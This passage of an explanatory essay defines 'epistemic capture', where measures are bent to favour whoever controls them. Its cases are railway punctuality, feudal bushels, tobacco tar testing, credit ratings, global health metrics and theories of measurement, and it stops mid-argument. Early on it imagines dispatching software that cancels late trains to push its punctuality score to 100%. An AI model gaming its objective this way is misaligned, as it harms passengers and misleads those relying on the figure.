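# Epistemic capture: how measuring tools come to serve the people who control them

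## What is epistemic capture?

Epistemic capture occurs when a tool that people rely on for knowledge gives results that favour whoever controls it. The tool may be a unit of weight, a school test, a credit score, or a standard set of tasks that buyers use to compare AI systems. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". "Capture" comes from the economics of regulation, where it describes agencies that end up serving the industries they oversee.

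Suppose a railway company publishes its own punctuality figure. It plans 100 trains for the day. Eighty arrive within five minutes of the timetable, ten arrive between five and ten minutes late, five arrive later still, and the company cancels the other five. A passenger who wants to arrive within five minutes of the promised time would count 80% of the trains as punctual. The company counts any train that arrives within ten minutes and leaves out cancelled trains, so it reports 90 out of 95, or about 95%. The company hasn't lied, and it can even print its counting rules below the figure, but people deciding between the train and the car will still think the railway is more reliable than it is.

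Passengers want to know how reliably the trains run. Reliability is the target quantity, which is what the measure is meant to track. The company can't measure reliability directly, so it counts arrivals within ten minutes of schedule. This count is a proxy, a countable stand-in for the target quantity. The owner is whoever controls the design and running of a measuring tool or system, with or without legal title to it. Here the company is both the owner and the party being measured, which is why the case looks suspicious from the start.

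Now let the company hand its dispatching over to software. An AI system works towards an objective function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which engineers train or program the system to make as large as possible. If the engineers pick the punctuality figure, the software has an easy move. The five very late trains drag the figure down, while cancelled trains do not touch it. Cancel all five and the figure rises from 95% to 100%, since 90 trains out of 90 now count as punctual. The passengers on those five trains would have got home late. Now they have no train at all. (The economist Maximilian Kasy puts the choice of the objective function, and who gets to make it, at the centre of his account of AI.)

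### A working definition

The phrase has no settled academic meaning, so any discussion has to fix one. On the working definition, epistemic capture exists when three conditions hold together:

1. Reliance: other people treat the tool's results as evidence.
2. Control: one party controls the tool's design or use.
3. Favourable departure: the results depart from the target quantity in that party's favour, because of that control.

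Reliance is the easiest to check. A railway that keeps a flattering figure to itself misleads nobody outside the company. Once passengers, ministers or investors act on the figure, its errors harm them and may benefit the company.

Control over a measuring tool includes more than the power to falsify results. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that whoever maintains an AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, decides which abilities to measure, how much each one counts, how hard the tasks are and when to retire the benchmark. But control alone is not capture. The philosopher Keith Harris, in *Epistemic Domination*, calls this capacity domination, which exists when one party can control the evidence available to another and the other cannot do the same in return. A party might hold that power for years and use it scrupulously. Those who depend on it would have reason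 to be nervous, but their measuring tools would still be sound.

Most disputes will be about favourable departure, because it combines three claims. The results must miss the target quantity, the miss must favour the owner, and the owner's control must explain it. A station clock that runs slow makes late trains look punctual, which benefits the company. But if the company bought the same clock as everybody else, its control does not explain the error. One way to test the causal claim is to ask what the figure would have been if someone with no stake in it had chosen the rules. A passengers' association would be very unlikely to leave cancelled trains out of the punctuality figures.

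Epistemic capture can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company's analysts make honest mistakes, half of which flatter the company. When managers see a bad figure, they suspect an error and send it back. When they see a good figure, they publish it. After a few rounds, only the flattering mistakes remain, and the public is as misinformed as if the managers had planned it, even though everyone in the office can truthfully say they only corrected errors.

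Competition can push the same way across a whole industry. *Scientific Capture*, an account of how corporations influence research, argues that a company that gave up such strategies for ethical reasons would lose market share. Companies use these strategies deliberately, but the incentive would remain even if their managers were replaced. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a similar argument about institutions that rely on market position where they should offer grounds for belief, and holds that one can identify their advantage "not by malice but by structure". The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but it fits the fact that outsiders can rarely observe intent, whereas anyone with the arrival times can recompute a punctuality figure. Intent still matters a great deal for blame and for fraud law.

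Almost every organisation publishes some figure about itself under rules it chose, and if the definition doesn't require intent, a careless reader could call all of them captured. The causal requirement has to prevent that. It also helps to treat capture as a matter of degree, since a punctuality figure can overstate performance by one point or by fifteen. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a volume of studies on regulatory capture, complain that many people still picture powerful firms inevitably buying their regulators and the public interest losing every time, which they find hard to reconcile with how regulation now works. They see capture as neither absolute nor one-dimensional.

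### How others use the phrase

You On AI Encyclopedia's *Epistemic Capture*, an unsigned, undated online entry with no scholarly standing, defines the term outright. Its definition is broader than the working definition. According to the entry, concentrated interests capture a field when they shape the categories, questions, metrics and vocabulary through which everyone understands it, and they can do this without anyone noticing. Its main example is the term "responsible AI", which directs attention to what companies can do within their existing operations, such as bias tests and transparency reports, and away from what happens to workers.

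The entry also includes the objection that interests always shape research, so the concept may treat an ordinary feature of institutions as a defect. This seems fair against the broad version, because if every vocabulary comes from somebody with interests, it is unclear what an uncaptured one would look like. A measuring tool is easier to judge because it comes with a claim about what it measures, and one can compare its results with that claim. This is the main reason for keeping the working definition narrow, even though it leaves out some of what worries people about corporate influence on ideas.

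Academic writers use the phrase in yet another sense. In *Epistemic capture through specialization in post-World War II parliamentary debate*, Ros and Wevers (2025) apply it to the Dutch House of Representatives between 1945 and 1995, where debate narrowed as members specialized. They used software to sort the speeches into topics, traced which topics appeared together, and found that debate split into separate specialist domains, especially between 1950 and 1975. In this sense of the phrase, a way of thinking captures the debate. For example, the farming specialists in parliament, known as the Green Front, came to set both agricultural policy and the terms in which other members could discuss it.

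That would not yet count under the working definition. It would count if, say, the Green Front had also controlled the farm-income statistics that the rest of parliament relied on, and those statistics had been biased in farmers' favor as a result. Some writing on AI and democracy also uses the phrase for the risk that AI systems trained on records of the past will increasingly determine what the public accepts as true, whether or not their owners benefit. These uses all express a worry that one perspective will crowd out the rest, but they differ on almost everything else, including who or what does the capturing.

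### Neighbouring ideas

The oldest related idea is regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known statement in 1971, when he wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this line and argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and industry's superior information make AI especially prone to regulatory capture. GIS Reports' *The intricacies of regulatory capture* retells a standard example from the 1930s, when restrictive American trucking rules protected the railways' freight business.

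Those rules gave the railways the decision they wanted, but could still have rested on accurate freight statistics. The punctuality poster, by contrast, misleads passengers without involving a regulator. The two kinds of capture meet when a regulator depends on the industry for its facts. *Beyond regulatory capture* argues that most studies of capture overlook this problem because they treat expertise as something that forms outside politics and can therefore be neutral. Its case study is the standards meant to protect the American electricity grid from cyberattack. In complex industries like this one, often only the companies have the knowledge needed to regulate them. If politics helps to form that expertise, keeping lobbyists away from the regulator comes too late to make it neutral.

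Cultural capture partly overlaps with epistemic capture. Regulators come to see the world as the industry does, without taking bribes. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, defines it as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour towards those of the firms they regulate, and that marginalise other viewpoints. The review condensed seven descriptions and ten proposed mechanisms into this definition, so this term was not settled either. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023) traces the process in the digital trade provisions of international agreements. Lobbyists built new arguments from ideas the policy network already accepted, officials adopted those arguments in their own research and in law, and the outcome looked like consensus.

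In *Making Good Financial Regulation*, Jenkins (2021) recalls watching bankers arrive at Downing Street during the 2008 financial crisis to advise the government on a problem that bankers had largely caused. Almost nobody from any other group was there to balance them. Jenkins, who then chaired both an investment firm and the trade association for the British investment industry, calls the capture at that moment complete, though he reports that officials consulted more widely over the following months. This is one man's recollection, and the government may have had an innocent reason to consult bankers, since they knew more than most people about the state of their own banks. Showing capture would require evidence that the advice was biased and that more balanced advice would have led to different decisions.

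Sismondo (2021) describes a more closely related concept in medicine, "epistemic corruption", in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. It occurs when a knowledge system seriously loses integrity and stops providing the trusted knowledge people expect of it. Sismondo draws on a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues that pooled 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach conclusions favourable to the product. Yet they did no worse on most standard checks of method and did better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment).

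Sismondo attributes the tilt to the companies' control over trials, for which he considers "funding" too weak a word. Companies and their contractors mostly design, run, analyse and write up the trials, and 70 to 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than independent researchers. The sponsor can choose the rival drug, the dose, the patients, the length of the trial and the outcome that counts. Each choice may be defensible on its own, but each gives the sponsor room to favour its product. Sismondo adds that the term "conflict of interest" fits badly here, because companies acting in their own interests have no conflict.

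Sponsored drug trials seem to meet all the conditions of epistemic capture. Doctors rely on them, sponsors control them, and the results tend to favour the sponsor. Sismondo infers that sponsorship causes this tendency. He reasons that other funders have no common direction in which to skew results, so the gap between industry-funded and other trials must come from industry. A sceptic can reply that companies may pick more promising drugs to test, which would raise their success rate without any bias. Sismondo's documented cases of spin and suppressed results weaken that reply, but they do not show how much of the gap drug selection might explain. His term is also broader than epistemic capture, because it covers cases where nobody need gain, such as epidemiological models whose weaknesses become entrenched as modellers keep adjusting them to fit the latest curve.

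Value capture happens in the people who use a measure. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes it as starting with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present a simplified and usually numerical version of those values, which then comes to dominate their reasoning unaltered. His opening example is a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because they had not reached the daily goal on their Fitbits (wristbands that count steps). It is not value capture to use a step count as a rough guide and check now and then whether it still serves one's health.

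The Fitbit may count steps accurately, and its wearer may have bought it for the motivation to walk more. So value capture can happen even when the measure is accurate and its owner isn't scheming. It can also happen without a reward. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, warned loudly that the index oversimplified, but governments still tried to raise their rank, even though no concrete prize was attached. Still, value capture helps the owner of a bad measure. Passengers who have come to treat the punctuality figure as the definition of reliability will not notice when it stops reflecting how reliable the service is.

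The last concept is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When a measure is used as a target, it tends to stop tracking what it was meant to track. The American law school rankings published by *US News and World Report* are an example, which Nguyen takes from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. The rankings depend heavily on the grades and test scores of incoming students and on the employment rate of graduates. A school that pursued some other mission, such as serving poor communities nearby, dropped a few places and promptly lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula. Administrators could do this in response to incentives without changing their own values. Many applicants, however, adopted "the best school" as their goal and let the rankings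 define "best", which is what Nguyen means by value capture. Showing epistemic capture would require evidence that the magazine had bent the formula to its own advantage, and nothing in this account suggests that it did.

Goodhart's law and epistemic capture still often occur together. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes regulators who define risky AI by the amount of computation used to train it. Companies can game such a threshold until it has little to do with danger. The paper also asserts, without demonstrating it, that industry-funded safety benchmarks let established companies grade themselves. A company that owns a benchmark can change the measure itself instead of having to find a way around a threshold set by someone else.

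### Sorting capture from other errors

Measures go wrong in several ways, most of which are not capture. Random error scatters results in both directions and tends to average out over many trains. Honest bias shifts them in one direction for reasons unrelated to who gains. Gaming is done by people who are being measured but do not run the tool. The railway can illustrate all three, if we suppose for the gaming case that a public regulator has taken over the punctuality figure.

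One of these categories can gradually turn into another. Suppose the company installs ordinary platform sensors that log every train half a minute early. This is honest bias, which any other buyer would also have had. Then an engineer reports the fault, but the repair keeps being postponed because nobody senior minds the current figure. If the sensors had logged trains half a minute late, the company would have sent a technician within a week. Nobody has altered the sensors, but the error now persists because of the company's control, so honest bias has become capture.

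| Kind of error | Railway example | Reliance: do others use the result as evidence? | Control: who runs the tool? | Favourable departure: does the result favour the controller because of its control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Staff misread arrival times, sometimes early and sometimes late | Yes | The company | No: the errors fall in both directions |
| Honest bias | Standard sensors log every train half a minute early, and nobody knows | Yes | The company | No: the result favours the company, but any buyer would have had the same fault |
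| Gaming by the measured | The company skips small stops so that late trains reach the terminus on time | Yes | The regulator | No: the result favours the company, which does not run the tool |
| Capture by the controller | The company allows ten minutes' grace and leaves out cancelled trains | Yes | The company | Yes: a body with no stake would have counted differently |

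## How have the owners of measuring tools bent them in the past?

Unlike the imaginary railway, which controlled every part of its punctuality figure, real owners have often controlled only one part of a measuring tool, but that can be enough to bend it. Feudal lords controlled the size of a unit. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes around a test procedure and later ran the test themselves. Banks paid the agencies that graded their bonds. A foundation now funds the institute whose estimates help guide the foundation's grants. The evidence of capture is much stronger for the lords than for the foundation.

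### Control of the unit: the lord's bushel

In early modern Europe, many peasants paid their dues in grain. Custom fixed how many bushels each holding owed, but a bushel was whatever the bushel container held, and the lord often controlled the container. The Polish economic historian Witold Kula explored the consequences in *Measures and Men* (1970).

Lords had a good reason to enlarge the bushel instead of raising the dues. As the political scientist Scott explains in *Seeing Like a State*, drawing on Kula, the level of dues was the outcome of long struggles, and peasants treated even a small increase as a breach of tradition. A bigger bushel raised the same revenue without changing the number of bushels owed. Kula estimates that the bushel used to collect the main feudal rent in France grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. With an increase of that size, a household that owed twelve bushels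 still owed twelve, but it handed over what used to be sixteen.

A lord could also keep the container and change how people filled it. Grain poured from shoulder height packs more tightly than grain poured from the waist. The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne calculated that a "striked" bushel, levelled off with a stick, held 172,000 grains of wheat and a heaped one held 220,160, or 28% more. The same lord might lend grain in small baskets and demand repayment in large ones.

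Peasants could see this for themselves because they handled the baskets every year, but they had difficulty proving it. Some places kept a standard bushel in metal, or carved one into the stone of the church, so that anyone could compare. *Quantification as Conflict* (Echterhölter, 2019) describes a dispute in Zederman, a village near Kraków, where the peasants could appeal to a royal decree on standard measures. In 1789 they complained that the castle took their oats and rye by the heaped bushel when it should have used the striked bushel. The castle had also seized the village's own bushel and would not give it back, so the peasants had nothing to check against.

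In France that year, communities and social orders drew up lists of grievances, the *cahiers de doléances*, for the coming meeting of the Estates General. There were about 40,000 of them, according to the University of Oregon's *Top Ten Grievances on the Eve of Revolution*. The commoners of the Third Estate consistently asked for equal measures in their lists, though this was hardly their main complaint. One slogan was "One King, One Law, One Weight, One Measure!" The clergy and nobility did not raise the subject, and Scott presumes they were content with things as they were. Their silence is stronger evidence than silence usually is because, as Shapiro and Markoff argue in *Officially Solicited Petitions*, people all over France had similar ideas of what a cahier should look like, so differences between the lists probably reflect who wrote them.

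One objection to Kula's account is that local measures varied enormously for innocent reasons. A *pinte* was 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil, and the difference need not have benefited anyone. The economist Douglass North, reviewing Kula's book, argued that people in any exchange exploit whatever the other side can't easily measure, and that peasants did so more than Kula implied. Scott himself mentions evidence of a long decline in French tithe payments, which suggests that peasants sometimes prevailed. These are good reasons not to treat every unusual bushel as a fraud, but they don't explain why a rent bushel would grow by a third in 42 years.

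Landowners also hired *feudistes*, specialists who could read old documents and knew feudal law, to find forgotten rights in the archives. Kula suspected that where the archives held no such rights, these men were tempted to argue that the measures had once been larger. He wrote that their verdicts were always "favourable to their employers". Gracchus Babeuf worked as a *feudiste* before he became a revolutionary.

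### Control of the procedure: tar and bees

From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published tar and nicotine readings for cigarette brands. A machine took one two-second puff of 35 millilitres every minute, a pattern that chemists at the American Tobacco Company had described in 1936. Companies put the readings in their advertisements, and both smokers and health officials relied on them. As late as 1981, US officials advised smokers who could not quit to switch to lower-tar brands, provided they did not smoke more or differently.

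They did smoke differently, and the design of the cigarettes made this easier. Manufacturers put a ring of tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. If air from the holes makes up half of each puff, the machine still draws 35 millilitres but collects roughly half as much tar. A smoker who misses the nicotine takes bigger puffs, puffs more often, or covers some of the holes with lips or fingers.

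Designing a cigarette to burn fast enough that the machine gets one fewer puff from it has the same effect (National Cancer Institute, 2001). The last few puffs deliver more tar and nicotine than the first few, so losing the last one lowers the reading noticeably. The FTC's method never required anyone to record or report the number of puffs.

The average tar reading of American cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell by more than 60% from the 1950s to the end of the century, according to the National Cancer Institute. But machine readings were a poor guide to what smokers took in. Jarvis and colleagues (2001) estimated the nicotine intake of about 2,000 English smokers from a by-product in their saliva. People who smoked brands with an average machine reading of 0.14 milligrams of nicotine took in about 1.2 milligrams per cigarette. For brands with an average reading of 0.91 milligrams, more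 than six times as high, the intake was about 1.3 milligrams, only about a tenth higher. The study measured nicotine, but the problem extends to tar because smokers adjust their puffing to get nicotine and take in tar with it.

The health evidence is mixed. *Health impact of "reduced yield" cigarettes* (Thun and Burns, 2001) found that some studies showed a lower risk of lung cancer, but not of other diseases, among people who smoked low-reading brands. *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (Song, Benowitz and colleagues, 2017) cites the US Surgeon General's 2014 conclusion that changes in cigarette design had increased one type of lung cancer, possibly because of the ventilation holes. Interaksyon quoted Peter Shields, who worked on that paper, as saying that the holes lower tar "only on a machine". If he is right, the holes that improved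 the reading may have made cigarettes more harmful.

Under the working definition, this began as gaming, because a regulator ran the test and the companies designed their products around it. That changed in 1987, when the FTC closed its laboratory and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, took over the testing in a laboratory of its own. The FTC still set the procedure, so the companies never had complete control. But they now ran a test that made their products look better than they were, and they understood its faults better than the public did. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the release of internal documents on how smokers compensate for weaker smoke. In 2006 a federal court found that the companies had deceived the public about "light" and "low tar" cigarettes, and in 2008 the FTC withdrew its support for the test.

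The industry is open about what ventilation is for. In conference slides, Fearon (2015), a scientist at British American Tobacco, called it a design tool that, among other things, lets cigarettes meet regulated limits for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. A different test was not hard to devise. Canada's "intense" method blocks the ventilation holes before the machine smokes the cigarette, and Fearon, Bowman and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Influence of cigarette filter ventilation on smokers' mouth level exposure* that this gives higher readings than the international standard method.

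A company can also benefit from a test that measures the wrong thing. Neonicotinoids are a class of insecticides that many scientists blame for part of the decline in insects. *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture* (Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues, 2021) describes the European dispute over how to test them on bees. Regulators want to know whether a product harms bees on real farmland, where bees forage up to 9 kilometres from the hive and the poison builds up over time. The tests that regulators accepted failed to detect this kind of harm, but scientists who exposed bees under more realistic conditions did find it. The manufacturers who apply for approval also supply most of the information that European authorities use, and a 2018 white paper criticised some national experts for reviewing their own work.

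The manufacturers clearly gained from insensitive tests, but it is harder to say whether they made the tests insensitive. Saltelli and colleagues think industry's strategy is to influence the methods, but they also give reasons why officials might have favoured standard tests anyway. A single European market needs one procedure, and many officials sincerely believe that standardised science is neutral. In that case, the bias would have been honest, at least at first. The tests didn't protect the products indefinitely, since the European Union restricted three neonicotinoids in 2013 and banned their outdoor use in 2018.

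Saltelli and colleagues put the bee dispute on the bottom rung of what they call an "epistemic ladder" of lobbying, where lobbyists contest the evidence or influence the methods that produce it. Higher up, they discredit or colonise the institutions that produce evidence. One example is the expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, in which four of the 52 members were ethicists. At the top, lobbyists try to change the framework in which evidence matters. For example, a forum representing fossil fuel, chemical and tobacco companies promoted an "innovation principle", under which officials should assess how any new rule would affect innovation. The principle appeared in an official European document in 2015.

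The ladder helps show that a company that loses an argument about a test can still try to change who judges the test. But only the bottom rung necessarily involves bending a measuring tool, and the ladder rests on five selected cases. Two of the paper's authors work for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the paper itself calls the ladder a rough simplification.

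*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) offers a much longer catalogue. It sorts findings from 68 publications about eight industries, from tobacco to gambling, into five broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific tactics. Several of these are about procedure. Companies control the design of studies they fund, promote criteria for scientific proof that unwelcome findings will fail, and then press regulators to adopt those criteria. Legg and colleagues searched for literature on industry influence and added works to fill gaps, so the catalogue can show the range of tactics but not how often companies use them or how often they succeed.

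### Payment of the measurer: credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA at the top. Investors originally paid for ratings through subscriptions. In the early 1970s the big agencies began charging issuers, the companies and banks that sell bonds.

By the 2000s, mortgage securities were the most profitable things to rate. A bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices. The lowest slice took the first losses, which protected the slices above it, and the top slice could earn an AAA rating. Many investors could hold only highly rated bonds, so the larger the AAA slice, the more the bank made on the deal. A few large banks brought the agencies much of this business, and each could take its next deal to a rival agency.

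According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), the rating agency Moody's gave nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities an AAA rating between 2000 and 2007, and 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. This shows that the ratings were wrong, but not yet that payment was the reason.

Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built by repackaging other debts, and found that a leading rating agency often approved a larger AAA slice than its own model implied. The upward adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA slice, and the securities with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

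Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's during those years. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose to match. The rise was confined to bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring higher fees. The comparison does not show which ratings were accurate, so Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh before and the switch may have corrected this. But it would be odd for such a correction to favour the customers who paid more.

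The agencies' defenders say that the models failed for other reasons. The models relied on data from years when American house prices had mostly risen, and they underestimated how many borrowers would default together if prices fell across the whole country. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) showed that small errors in such assumptions grow very large when banks pool slices of existing securities and slice them again. Several of the banks that built these securities also kept billions of dollars' worth of AAA slices and lost heavily on them, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had known the grades were inflated. And issuers had paid for ordinary corporate ratings for three decades without a comparable disaster.

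This reply is strong on the size of the crash but does less to explain adjustments on top of the model that favoured the paying customer. Both accounts are probably partly right, and they overlap, because an agency that earns its fees from optimistic grades has little reason to look for the scenario its model left out. Investigators later published internal emails in which some analysts doubted their own ratings. Standard & Poor's settled American government claims for about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's for about $864 million in 2017.

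### Funding of the institution: the burden of disease

Health planners often compare diseases by the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, weighted by severity. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle runs the Global Burden of Disease study, which produces the best-known estimates.

*Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (Abdi, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Gates Foundation gave $105 million to found the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in 2007 and another $279 million in 2017. The foundation also uses evidence based on disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to set its priorities and evaluate the programmes it funds. The paper calls this a "structural circularity". The grants were public, but Abdi, Bashir and colleagues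 object to one donor being involved in both measuring need and responding to it.

They add that the estimates leave a lot of room for judgement. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, reliable health records are scarce, so modellers fill the gaps. IHME and the World Health Organization have differed by 15 to 20% on deaths of children under five in several regions. The disability weights are also open to dispute. A panel of health professionals, mostly from rich countries, set the original weights. IHME's revision for 2010 used surveys of the general public, including some people in poorer countries, but a household survey in Cape Town still produced significantly different weights.

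There is a good deal to say in defence of the estimates. Abdi and colleagues themselves credit them with drawing political attention to mental illness, which death statistics had hidden, and with informing policy on tobacco, diet and air quality. These examples also sit awkwardly with the suspicion of capture. The Gates Foundation is best known for its work on infectious disease and child health, and a donor bending the numbers to justify its own programmes would hardly begin with depression. IHME has revised its weights in response to criticism, and rival estimates exist for comparison. (The rivals are not wholly independent, since the foundation is also one of the World Health Organization's largest donors.)

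People clearly rely on IHME's estimates, and the foundation's funding gives it at least the means to control them. The case lacks evidence that the estimates err in the foundation's favour. A gap of 15 to 20% between two sets of estimates means that at least one is wrong, but not that the error favours the foundation. To show capture, a critic would have to find that IHME's estimates run high for the diseases the foundation already funds, and that its money explains why. Abdi and colleagues do not attempt this. They argue for more diverse funding and for democratic control of measurement bodies, and one can accept that argument without believing that any figure is biased. The grain measures suggest why it might be worth acting early, since the villagers could no longer check anything once the castle had taken the bushel.

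### Which routes need a dishonest act?

Bushels, tar readings and AAA grades all kept their labels while what the labels stood for changed, and the people who relied on them couldn't easily check. A health ministry that receives a modelled estimate is just as dependent on a figure it can't easily check, though nobody has shown that the estimate has moved in the funder's favour.

A lord who secretly swapped the basket was cheating, while one who openly insisted on heaped bushels was using his power. A cigarette company could lower its reading while obeying every rule of the test. It deceived smokers by letting them believe that the reading applied to them.

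Paying the measurer can distort results even when every measurer is honest. Suppose three agencies each make an honest error, and each is as likely to rate a bond too high as too low. The issuer asks all three for a preliminary view and hires the most generous. If the errors are independent, the published rating is too high seven times out of eight, because it is too low only when all three agencies err downwards. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) developed this argument about what is known as ratings shopping, and found that the effect is stronger for complicated securities, where honest opinions differ more. Funding could work in the same way if a foundation supports the researchers whose approach it finds most convincing, and its money helps make their approach the standard one.

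## If every measure embodies values, what makes one captured?

Burden-of-disease estimates rely on disability weights, which set how bad it is to live with, say, blindness compared with depression. Somebody has to choose these weights because no instrument can measure them in a patient, and the choice will move money towards some illnesses and away from others. If every measure embodies somebody's values in this way, there is no neutral figure to compare it with, and calling a measure "captured" is just a way of objecting that it serves one's opponents.

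This objection is strongest for choices that Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, calls value-laden, meaning that the evidence does not force them and they have morally significant consequences. Carbon accounting involves such a choice. When a factory in one country makes a phone for a buyer in another, statisticians can assign the emissions to either country. Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice affects which country is blamed. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit isn't value-laden, because nothing of moral importance depends on it. Choosing thermometers over people's impressions to track global temperature isn't either, because the evidence settles the matter.

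Carbon accounting is harder to judge than the punctuality figure. For punctuality, one could ask how a body with no stake in the result would have counted, but it is hard to find a country with no stake in how carbon is counted.

### Foucault and the missing baseline

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault gave this worry its best-known form. In his histories of asylums, clinics and prisons, he traced how institutions that controlled people also produced knowledge about them. A school examination does both. It gives teachers a ranking of their pupils, which is real knowledge, and gives pupils a reason to sit still and learn what the school has chosen to teach. Without the school's authority there would be no results, so teachers can't have this knowledge without that power.

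In the interview *Truth and Power*, Foucault recalls that Marxists had a tradition of discussing "science" but no vocabulary for asking about the political function of medicine. He used the phrase "regime of truth" for the arrangements by which a society decides what counts as true. In a reference entry, Deere explains that Foucault asked what ties people to a particular regime, including which practices it requires and which kinds of discourse it accepts, rather than what makes knowledge possible for people in general.

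Someone who takes this view can still say that a lord cheated with his basket. But they will add that an honest basket also has power behind it, since it measures a rent that peasants had little choice about paying. That is true, and it is a good reason to ask who decided there should be a measure at all, but it helps much less in telling a bad measure from a tolerable one. Fraser (1981) made the classic version of this complaint in *Foucault on Modern Power*, whose subtitle attributes both "empirical insights" and "normative confusions" to Foucault. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, lists several variants from Fraser and other critics, including the demand for a common standard that would separate "acceptable from unacceptable forms of power".

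Late in his life, Foucault did distinguish ordinary power, which people can resist, from domination, which they hardly can. The castle that confiscated its village's bushel had moved some way towards domination. But this distinction, like Harris's, applies to relations between people rather than to the accuracy of their measures.

### Why weak institutions turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that professions and agencies adopt numbers and fixed rules less because they are powerful than because outsiders don't trust their judgement. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants insisted that bare figures mislead and that accounts need expert interpretation. Regulators worried about investor confidence pressed for standard categories, and the accountants largely lost. Victorian Britain's actuaries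 did better, persuading the government to rely on their skill and on private understandings, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book on the subject in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

Porter's main example is cost-benefit analysis, which the US Army Corps of Engineers developed before economists took it up. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Electricity companies and railways disliked competition from public dams and canals, so they sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's traffic forecasts and interest rates. They rarely won, but they forced the Corps to spell out its methods.

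Then the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was supposed to decide which agency got the job, but the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, the government moved towards uniform methods and recruited academic economists to apply them.

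If Porter is right, a number's impartial appearance may mostly be a sign that its makers were under suspicion. That suspicion is still useful when it leads them to fix a rule in advance, because they then have less room to bend each result. But such a rule also gives discretion to whoever writes it. Porter notes that standardised mental tests in American schools went together with principals asserting authority over teachers. A principal could follow the testing rules exactly and still gain from the use of tests.

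### Building the measure with those affected

If a measure must embody somebody's values, perhaps they should be those of the people it affects. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) make this case for measures of "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. When we say that somebody has high well-being, we report a fact about them and also judge that their life is going well.

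Alexandrova and Fabian think researchers have three options with such a concept. They can turn it into a technical term and drop the evaluation, defend a value judgement of their own, or settle the judgement through a legitimate political process. They prefer the third for research close to policy. Some researchers already call life-satisfaction surveys democratic, because respondents judge their lives by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked the respondents whether a score from 1 to 10 was a fair way to represent their well-being.

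They tried their approach with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether its work helped people to thrive. A survey of the charity's users drew 1,550 responses. A working group then brought together equal numbers of people who had been through sudden financial hardship, charity staff and academics, and members interviewed people from the other groups. Twelve more people with experience of hardship scrutinised the resulting theory of thriving. The project paid participants who had experienced hardship the London living wage.

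The charity had already found that standard tools suited it badly. One type of questionnaire was too long to impose on someone desperate for money, and questions about subjective well-being barely registered the changes its help made. When Alexandrova and Fabian wrote, the group had produced a concept of thriving and some possible questions, but not yet a validated scale.

They accept that participation can become box-ticking, and that special interests can take it over to make themselves look legitimate. Their own case gives some idea of how that might happen. Turn2us wanted the measure to track its own impact, recruited many of the participants and supplied the chair. Nothing suggests that it abused this position, but the process alone could not have guaranteed that it wouldn't.

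### What happened when seismologists left stakeholders out

Ohnesorge thinks proposals of this kind assume that there are many routes to a sound quantitative scale, which nobody has shown. The proposals need many routes because groups differ in their values, so each may need its own version of a measure. Physical scientists have often needed decades or centuries to find one route. His counterexample is the measurement of earthquakes.

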